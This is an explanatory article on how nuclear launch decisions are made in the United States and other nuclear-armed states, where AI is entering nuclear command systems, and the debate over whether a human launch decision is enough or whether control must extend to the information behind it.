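# Human control over nuclear launch when AI enters command systems

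## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI enters the process

Human control over nuclear launch means that people, not machines, decide whether a state uses its nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has a system for warning its leaders of an attack and carrying their orders to its forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It includes satellites, radars, computers and radio links, as well as procedures and the people who follow them.

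Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns from data, is newer, and several nuclear-armed governments have responded to it by promising that a human will always decide on nuclear use. They have never agreed on what the promise requires. A president with a correct warning, an hour to think and the freedom to refuse is plainly in control, but this is less clear when the president has six minutes and a computer's assessment that there is no way to check. The details of the launch procedure therefore matter, and the United States has published more about its procedure than any other state.

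The American nuclear command system is a patchwork of separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250, and the Pentagon is now replacing many parts of the network. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems, according to the retired lieutenant general John Shanahan in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

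NC3 must meet the always/never requirement, which means that nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (2026), Peter Hays's report for the Federation of American Scientists, also gives the official names for these two demands, positive control and negative control. The demands conflict. For example, a warning system set to miss no attacks will raise more false alarms than one allowed to miss a few. Any proposal to add AI to NC3 can therefore help meet one demand while making the other harder to meet.

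### The American chain, step by step

If Russia fired many land-based missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket engines. Some minutes later, as the missiles climbed above the horizon, ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England would detect them too. The United States built the first of these radars between 1957 and 1967 to watch the shortest flight paths across the Arctic. The military wants evidence from both satellites and radars because the same fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Hays says this rule is officially called "dual phenomenology" and that a satellite report alone might still be enough to wake the president.

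Warning officers then judge whether the data show a real attack and how sure they are. If the signs hold up, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon brings more senior people onto a series of secure, scripted conference calls. Officers weigh the warning data on the early calls. As the evidence grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response, then a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. Officers can also stop partway through, as they did in 1979, when a training tape set off a false alarm and they never convened the missile attack conference.

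The president joins the call from wherever he is. A military aide who is always near him carries the "football", a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the others on the line include the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who give the president their assessment of the possible attack. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, explains his options. Planners wrote most of these long before the crisis, but STRATCOM can adapt them as events unfold, for instance to offer a limited strike instead of a very large one.

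The president then has sole authority to decide, which means nobody else needs to consent. General John Hyten told senators at a confirmation hearing that as STRATCOM commander he would give advice, but the power to order a launch lay with the president. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his own position in a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. He wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". If the president ordered a launch, Milley would join a conference to authenticate the order and ensure that the president was fully informed, but he could not veto the order.

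Accounts differ on where this power comes from. The Congressional Research Service (2024) says it is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and that military advisers must transmit and carry out the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* puts more weight on policy tradition, beginning with NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required." Congress could more easily require a second person's approval if the power rests on tradition than if it comes from the Constitution. Officers may still refuse an illegal order, as Hyten said publicly in 2017 that he would. But lawyers review the standing options in advance, and an officer with minutes to act would have trouble showing that one of them had become unlawful.

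The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", which he keeps on or near him. This authentication confirms only who is giving the order, not whether the order is wise or the warning behind it is true.

The command center turns the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted text, and sends it by several routes at once. Satellites and ordinary radio reach the bombers and the missile fields. For submarines, aircraft trail long antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so the boats can receive the message without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators they already hold. Two authorized people must act together, and on most US weapons a coded lock, the permissive action link, blocks arming until the right code arrives. If the order was a mistake, commanders can still recall a bomber, but nobody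 can recall or disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

### The minutes available

According to figures Hays cites, an intercontinental attack may leave only 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and missiles from a nearby submarine, or regional or hypersonic weapons, may leave only a few. The time each step would take is less certain. The best-known public estimates came from Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer and later a scholar of nuclear command. He estimated that warning crews would take about three minutes to make their first judgment and that the briefing of options could shrink to thirty seconds. He allowed about five minutes from the president's order to the launch of land-based missiles, and about fifteen for submarines. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to make the decision.

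These numbers are rough and come from different years, so adding them would not give a reliable total, but they do show where the time goes. Physics constrains detection and flight times, and the transmission of orders has been drilled for decades, so the time people spend thinking is the easiest to shorten.

The six minutes apply only if the president wants to launch on warning, meaning that he orders retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. He might do so because the land-based missiles sit in fixed silos and could be destroyed before he used them. He could also ride out the attack and retaliate later with whatever survived, above all the submarines. Hays describes a third option, launching after the first detonations, which he calls launch under attack. (American officials often use that phrase for what others call launch on warning.) US plans contain elements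 of all three, and the government deliberately leaves open which it would choose. Shanahan says that some nuclear decisions would come after days or weeks of deliberation. The short deadline is therefore partly a result of policy, and faster computers are only one way to give the president more time.

### How other nuclear-armed states differ

Less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the command system, and outside accounts differ on whether the president could order a launch without the other two. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet backup system known as "Dead Hand", for getting a launch order to the forces after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

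In China, authority to order a nuclear launch rests with the top leadership of the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing a strike. The Pentagon has reported in recent years that China is developing the satellites, radars and procedures it would need to launch on warning, which would bring it closer to the American timetable and its risks.

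Britain and France have no land-based missiles in silos, so they have less reason to hurry a launch decision. The French president alone can order nuclear use. In Britain the decision belongs to the prime minister, who also writes a "letter of last resort" to the captain of each missile submarine, with instructions in case all contact with the government is lost. The letter records a human decision, but the prime minister makes it years ahead, without knowing the circumstances. Hays notes that there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

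### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the human role in an automated system by its place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

These labels apply to single functions, and a nuclear launch involves many functions. For example, software might remove from an operator's screen every radar track that it classifies as harmless. The president and the officers who authenticate the order would still be in the loop for the launch decision, but no human would be in the loop for the removed tracks unless somebody reviewed the deletions. A government can therefore truthfully report that it keeps a human in the loop without specifying which functions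 it means.

Dissatisfaction with this vocabulary led to another phrase, "meaningful human control". It came from Article 36, a small British organization that campaigns on weapons and humanitarian law. The group used it in a 2013 critique of the British government's policy on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets by themselves. It later argued that a person who simply presses a fire button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense. Diplomats took up the phrase in the talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva in 2014. The United States has preferred a phrase from its 2012 directive on such weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

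Hays applies the phrase "meaningful human control" to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and treats it as a goal of modernization, but doesn't say where the phrase began. For a launch order, it means that the human has the information, time, understanding and authority to decide otherwise. This raises a different problem from the one that worried critics of autonomous weapons, who feared that no human would be present when a machine attacked. The American nuclear chain includes a human with full authority by design, so the doubts are about whether that person would have the information, time and understanding.

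### Rules, learned models and language models

Hays traces automation in the American system back to its beginnings. SAGE, an air defense network of the 1950s, used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors toward bombers. The Arctic radars automatically filtered cluttered returns, which was too difficult for operators to do unaided. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were matching infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from the background. Governments therefore decided long ago that machines should help detect a nuclear attack.

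The kind of software has changed. In rule-based automation, programmers write the conditions themselves, such as treating a heat source as a possible missile if it exceeds a set brightness and moves in a certain way. The rules may be bad, but when the system errs, an engineer can usually find the rule responsible. With machine learning, developers give the system many labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the labels. The system may learn patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, so it can be hard to explain why it gave a particular answer. For nuclear warning, developers have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to rely on test flights, space launches and simulations.

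Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text. They are unlikely to replace a radar filter, but they are suited to summarizing intelligence, drafting assessments and comparing options, which puts them closer to the conference call and the briefing. Their errors can be hard to spot there because they read like any other sentence in the report. The term "AI in NC3" covers both rule-based software and language models, but the reasons for letting rule-based software screen radar returns do little to justify letting a language model describe an adversary's intentions.

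### Where AI stands along the chain in late 2026

For now, the Pentagon is focusing mostly on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to these uses, though progress on the nuclear side continues, for example in cybersecurity for NC3. The use of AI varies from one step of the launch chain to the next.

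**Detection.** Rana Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that existing early-warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators still interpret the data. Machine learning is starting to be used for peripheral tasks. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with learning algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. This work serves the "never" half of the requirement, since fewer false tracks mean fewer false alarms. But a filter that discards real missile tracks would undermine the "always" half, and operators might not notice the fault until an actual attack.

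**Assessment.** The plans for this stage are more ambitious. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The software should give confidence scores and show where its information came from. Its alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or fully automated. It should also feed other machines directly, to drive automated command-and-control processes.

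*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a way to reduce confusion in missile defense. The call for proposals does not mention nuclear command, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon is automating nuclear warning. But the two missions overlap. The upgraded early-warning radars that watch for a nuclear attack now also serve missile defense, and an officer who has seen a single combined picture of incoming missiles will remember it when the nuclear conference call begins.

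Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, examined the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across all the services, which includes integrating NC3 as one of its five lines of effort. The plan's three pillars are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to "make sense", where it would organize and analyze incoming data to speed up commanders' decisions. Hays describes the program as focused on conventional operations but says its tools bear directly on nuclear ones.

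Certification is also an unresolved problem. Today's main warning satellites went through a formal process to show that they would perform exactly as intended, even in an extreme crisis. The Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites, some of which may contribute to nuclear warning without having passed that process. Hays asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from such sources, and what assurance is possible once learning software helps combine the data. He offers no settled answer, and work on the problem is lagging behind the deployment of the new satellites.

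General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that adoption was still incomplete. By January 2026, Hays reports, STRATCOM had begun exploring such uses. The United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

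So far, there are only proposals for what an AI tool might do at this step. Hays imagines something like a war game that runs during the crisis and estimates how an adversary would react to each American move. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a model could track which targets other weapons had already destroyed and recommend leaving them off the list. Software that proposes options has more influence on a decision than software that cleans up a radar picture, because it helps determine which choices the president hears about.

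Language models may enter this step indirectly. US agencies were already piloting them in 2025, and the military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Shanahan worries that an assessment drafted with a language model for an ordinary purpose could later be used, unlabeled, in nuclear planning. He considered the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence work. Models have improved since then, but his worry about unlabeled use applies however good they get, because a leader who does not know that a model shaped the briefing cannot ask how far to trust it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of language models in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

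Governments have most clearly excluded AI from the decision to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. The presidents of the United States and China endorsed a simpler version in November 2024. In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

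Chris McGuire suggested a commitment like the one in these texts while working at the White House in 2021. He wanted to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects it to be very useful in early warning and detection. He calls the common reading of the texts as a ban on AI throughout NC3 "profoundly wrong". McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd at the time, and that it got into the review partly because they had larger concerns.

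**Authentication and transmission.** The cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention matters most obviously at this stage, where a real order has to arrive intact and a false one has to be rejected. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has been developing software agents that defend critical networks on their own. The satellites due to take over protected communications in the 2030s have a design that can accommodate machine learning. AI could also reroute messages around damaged links faster than human operators, but Hays rates this as a medium risk. A network that reconfigures itself in a crisis could leave a key decision-maker off the call. His low-risk category includes predicting when an antenna needs maintenance, monitoring the state of the forces and running training exercises.

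**Execution.** According to Vaddi, no US nuclear delivery system currently has an autonomous capability, and the crews, keys and coded locks remain. For the longer term, Vaddi asked whether a human must approve each strike, or only the first decision, if a president approves an overall option and the weapons then find their own targets. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and he pointed to American concern about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone.

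### Gaps in the public record

Published statements partly conflict on whether nuclear states are bringing AI into NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Nine months later, Scharre and Depp described AI in NC3 cybersecurity as work under way, and Northrop's missile-tracking software predates both statements. Timing explains some of the difference, but more of it comes from how broadly each writer defines NC3. A broad definition includes a model that protects the network or filters tracks before they reach a warning officer, while a narrow one treats it as part of a neighboring system. Shanahan thinks that indirect integration through such neighboring systems is "all but certain".

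Outsiders do not know whether the certified path from the warning satellites to the president now includes any machine-learning component. The directives that govern certification are classified. The procedures for passing authority to others if an attack cut off the president are also classified, including the role of the senior officer aboard the airborne command post, who can direct nuclear operations if the ground centers stop working. This leaves some doubt about who would exercise the promised human control in the worst case.

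The other nuclear states have published even less. Vaddi, who worked on the American side of the talks with China, says that how each country is building AI into its military is a well-kept secret. Much of what is known about the United States comes from contract notices, congressional testimony and company announcements, which describe tools that somebody wants to buy or sell. It is harder to find out whether a tool later entered service. In November 2026, Agahi could still say only that Northrop was developing its filter in 2024.

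## The view that a human decision to launch is enough

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. In October 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia and India have since made statements.

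The wording varies, but most of the promises focus on the decision to use a nuclear weapon and require a human to make it. They largely leave each state to decide what machines do before that point.

### The case for a minimal rule

The launch decision is close to the last point at which a person can stop a mistake. A faulty radar or a badly trained model may produce a false warning, but where the rule holds, no launch follows until a person orders it. That person also answers for the order, which no machine can do. Russia regards the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force, and China wants humans to take "the ultimate responsibility", according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements compiled by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

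The rule doesn't depend on AI performing badly. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that militaries must name the decisions that stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". A ban based on machines being unreliable would lose its justification once they became reliable. The head of Russia's missile forces gave this weaker kind of reason in a December 2024 interview that Su and colleagues quote, calling it "currently impractical" to replace the human in a nuclear decision because the technology had not yet been "fully studied and worked out".

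Rivals can also share the rule although they organize their forces differently. In China, as Su and colleagues point out, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition also takes in warning, planning and the direction of forces. A treaty limiting "AI in NC3" would therefore mean one thing in Beijing and another in Washington. But every nuclear-armed state has some person or group with the power to order a launch, and a state can promise to keep it that way without describing its sensors or revealing how many minutes its leader would have. (Israel is an awkward case, since it does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons and could hardly promise to control them.)

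Finally, the rule leaves states free to use AI where they expect it to help. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the American law, presents this as an advantage. It describes the law as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorization to humans. Chris McGuire, who proposed such a commitment inside the White House in 2021, wanted the same division. In January of that year, a commission appointed by the US government had similarly recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

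### What the texts cover

The main texts are short enough to compare side by side. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

| Text | Key words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Critical steps before and after the decision |
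| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human in the loop, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same steps, for both starting and ending nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
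| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, not only on use |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Before and after the decision, with no mention of "critical" actions |
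| Russian report to the same conference, May 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no step named |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

The wording that Biden and Xi endorsed covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to a software filter that hides seemingly harmless radar tracks from warning officers. The 2022 texts might apply, since a hidden track could be "critical to informing" the president. But Su and colleagues found that no state has fully spelled out which actions that phrase covers, so a government could class its filter as a routine aid.

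The wording of these commitments also matters. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop", which the Pentagon defined in 2012 as requiring an operator to select and authorize specific targets. That definition suits a missile battery but is hard to apply to an intelligence summary, where nobody is selecting a target. The three-state paper's phrase, "control and involvement", fits such work better but requires less, since a supervisor who glances at the output is arguably involved.

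*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) also commits France, the United Kingdom and the United States to a deliberate process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". This promise is rarely quoted in the debate, though it goes well beyond requiring a human to decide. It appears two items before the sentence on human control, but it is not linked to AI and gives no figure for sufficient time. It is hard to reconcile with a launch-on-warning option that might leave the president six minutes.

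Congress took a different approach in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It listed three things that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of positive human action when forces carry out the president's decision. All three concern what happens around or after an order, and the list does not include the quality of the information behind the order. Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, while urging particular care. The section states a policy on what AI "should not" do but contains no prohibition.

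The American wording changed again in May 2026, when a Trump administration report kept the commitment to a human in the loop but left out the words "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, and the change may only have shortened the text. Read literally, though, the old sentence required a human at every critical action, while the new one might require only one human somewhere in the process of informing the president. Without the word "critical", the promise could also be read more broadly, as covering every action that informs the president, however small.

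The difference has some practical importance. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyze and interpret large streams of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll did not say that these tools contribute to nuclear decisions. But "informing" a decision consists of analysis and interpretation, so the command will need some view of which reading applies.

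Britain's own pledge, in its defense AI strategy of June 2022, concerns who has authority over the weapons rather than any step in a procedure. Britain says it will maintain "human political control" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which plainly allows for AI in those systems. China's white paper has an even wider subject, and its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized actions, which is only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. If a false warning led China's leaders to authorize a launch, that launch would not be an unauthorized action. India's reference to "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising alert levels or moving warheads, but a one-sentence statement to a diplomatic conference is thin evidence that India chose the plural deliberately.

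### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Russia wants to keep the term out of international agreements. In its comment on a 2024 UN resolution on military AI, it objected that the term has no clear definition in international law. According to the Arms Control Association, it raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to requirements that AI be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

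In the same comment, which dealt with military AI in general, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and described several ways to exercise it. But it opposes a shared standard by which others could judge whether its control is good enough. If a treaty required control to be "meaningful", somebody would have to decide whether a state's control qualified, and Russia does not want a conference of other states to make that decision.

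The complaint about definitions has some merit. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Russia's own phrase has the same problem: in its 2026 report, Russia called the decisive role of human judgment an "immutable constant", but without a definition of "decisive", nobody could show that this role had changed.

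Su and colleagues report that some analysts explain Russia's stance less charitably, as a desire for strategic advantage. They also report that Russia has called talk of governance frameworks premature because states lack a common understanding. That argument is circular, because states are unlikely to reach a common understanding if they postpone the talks that could produce one.

### Attempts to write the rule into US law

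Congress has considered several versions of the rule, which differ in the human control they require. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have prohibited the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system not subject to meaningful human control. Members of both parties sponsored it, but it did not become law.

Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, from March, would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office says this clause is meant to keep the launch decision with the commander in chief, but execution comes after the decision. A strict reader could conclude that the bill bans using AI to help carry out a presidential launch order but allows using it to recommend one.

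Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, classes AI that selects nuclear targets, not only AI that executes a launch, as a high-consequence application. A senior official, at least an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve such an application in writing after realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using it. According to the Arms Control Association, Gillibrand also proposed an outright ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

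The narrowest version has advanced furthest. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would bar the secretary of defense from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute provides otherwise. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act that largely follows their bill but adds "or detonation" to the nuclear clause. The committee left out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It approved the whole defense bill by 18 votes to 9, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists Slotkin and Gillibrand among the nine who voted against it.

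If enacted, this would be a real but modest change from Section 1638. "May not use" is a prohibition, but read literally, it binds the secretary of defense and not the president, who alone decides whether to launch. A president who asked a language model whether to retaliate would not clearly be violating it.

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was not yet law in October 2026. In the middle of that month, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only committee in the Senate. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong AI limits into the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

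### Approving what a machine has already settled

The main objection to the minimal rule is that a human can formally make a decision that software has effectively already made. Suppose that one program has filtered the radar tracks, another has estimated a 98 percent chance that the attack is real, and a third has ranked three possible responses. The president has six minutes to decide and picks the top-ranked response. This fully satisfies both Biden and Xi's wording and the Senate committee's. Yet the president has added very little to the decision, and he had no way to find out whether the first program was wrong.

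Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, made this case to an assembly of Nobel laureates in July 2026. He called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and one of his worries was that a hurried leader might choose from countermoves devised by algorithms. Other critics, quoted by Su and colleagues, think that without benchmarks such commitments give "little more than an illusion of safety". If they are right, the pledges could do some harm, because a public that believes the problem is solved will not press for anything stricter.

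Some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike the rule for a different reason. They worry that insisting on a human decision would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. They raised this concern in closed meetings when the United States wanted to include the 2022 sentence on human control in its 2023 declaration on military AI, which it was asking other governments to back. The United States took the sentence out.

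None of the seven states' pledges addresses the charge of rubber-stamping, so a reply has to be inferred from the position itself. Its defenders can grant that a president might approve a machine's conclusion without much thought and still hold that this is better than having no president in the process. A person can hesitate or ask for another hour, even if most would not, and a launch system with no human step removes that chance. Such a system is not pure fantasy, given the Soviet work on Perimeter and the arguments some strategists still make for automatic retaliation.

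They can also point out that, among nuclear-armed states, the Arms Control Association lists only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as supporters of the broad 2022 wording. The first three wrote it, and Pakistan endorsed it through the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea. The joint statement by the American and Chinese presidents covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Insisting on the broader wording might have meant getting no commitment from China.

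This is a good argument for requiring a human decision to launch, but it doesn't show that the requirement is enough. According to Pranay Vaddi, none of the United States' nuclear delivery systems can act autonomously today, and no president has proposed giving up the decision. The requirement is therefore easy for the United States to meet, and meeting it changes little about how the country uses AI in the minutes before the president decides.

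## The view that control must extend to the information behind the decision

Critics of the minimal rule agree that a person should give the launch order, but they want human control to cover the minutes before the president decides as well. A leader acts on what he believes is happening and on the responses he believes he has. If software has determined both, he may have very little influence on the outcome despite his full authority.

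John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who supports military AI, has made this case at length. In 2019, as director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he said that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", referring to nuclear command (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

In his 2025 article, Shanahan describes the launch decision as the end of a long process. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A promise that a human will decide covers only decision-making, but many proposed uses of AI belong to planning and monitoring. He worries that an error in one model could spread through connected systems and grow. He is also concerned about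 AI agents, programs that take actions across networks on their own, because prohibitions on an agent are much harder to enforce than instructions to carry out a task.

He went further in a speech on 11 September 2026, published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He said the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, more than from giving AI authority over weapons. He called one form of this danger "epistemic capture" and considered it more insidious than automation bias, which he described as too much confidence in a machine's output.

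An officer who accepts a false missile track because the computer is usually right shows automation bias, and a colleague with other information could correct him. In what Shanahan seems to mean by capture, the same models would have supplied the colleague's information too. Both officers might rightly be skeptical of any single output and still have no independent belief to compare it with. Shanahan links this risk to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which can contribute to almost any document a staff produces.

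Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, take a similar position, with a focus on human judgment. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's systems could already set off a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. According to NTI (2025), advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, had earlier raised the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if new technology makes that person's information unreliable.

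### Filtering and ranking

Satellites and radars collect far more data than anyone could look at, so a warning system has to discard most of it. The information overload that Slovic and Lin describe makes a stronger filter more attractive, but people rarely notice what a filter has removed.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. An officer who sees a doubtful radar track can ask about it, but if software has deleted the track, neither he nor the president, who relies on his judgment, has a reason to ask.

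A ranked list of options works differently, because the leader can see it and reject it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also worries that menus made by algorithms may neglect more creative solutions. With six minutes left, a president is unlikely to think of a response that nobody has listed, such as telephoning the other side. Amoroso and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency of people's later judgments to stay close to the first proposal they hear, even when they reconsider it.

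The figures attached to each option can also change the choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans that traced support for nuclear strikes to several biases. These included judging by feeling (the affect heuristic), failing to feel more concern as the number of victims grows (psychic numbing), and judging an option by comparison with the others presented. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose.

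A planning tool would supply that kind of projection, and a wrong one could sway a president who distrusts nuclear weapons. But the participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, so the results may not apply to trained officers and their commander in chief. The survey also covers only human judgment, which is half of Slovic and Lin's argument. The claim that AI makes these biases worse needs separate evidence, some of which comes from the experiments on automation bias.

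### Compressed time

Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide on nuclear use. Supporters of AI in early warning agree that leaders need more time to think and expect faster data processing to provide it.

Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion, because somebody has to check what the software reports. They give three reasons why good test results would not remove the need for checking. Accuracy is a statistical measure, so an officer cannot use it to determine whether a particular alert is one of the rare mistakes. Learned systems also make errors that a human observer would easily avoid. And many are opaque, so finding out why the system raised an alert takes still more time.

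High accuracy is not enough. Suppose satellites detect 50,000 harmless heat sources a year and a model correctly dismisses 99.99 percent of them. It would still raise five false alarms a year. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so every alarm the model had raised to date would have been false. If the model delivered an alert two minutes sooner but officers needed three more minutes to check it, the president would have one minute less to decide.

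The chapter contains no measurements of checking times, and it rightly concludes only that the extra time "may offset" the gain. Officers already check warnings from older systems, so the time needed to check a learned model should be compared with the time needed to check the software it replaces. An independent radar can also confirm an alert without anyone understanding the model. But the radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, however fast a computer processes the satellite data. If the president insists on evidence from both sensors, part of the time that AI saves will be spent waiting for the radar.

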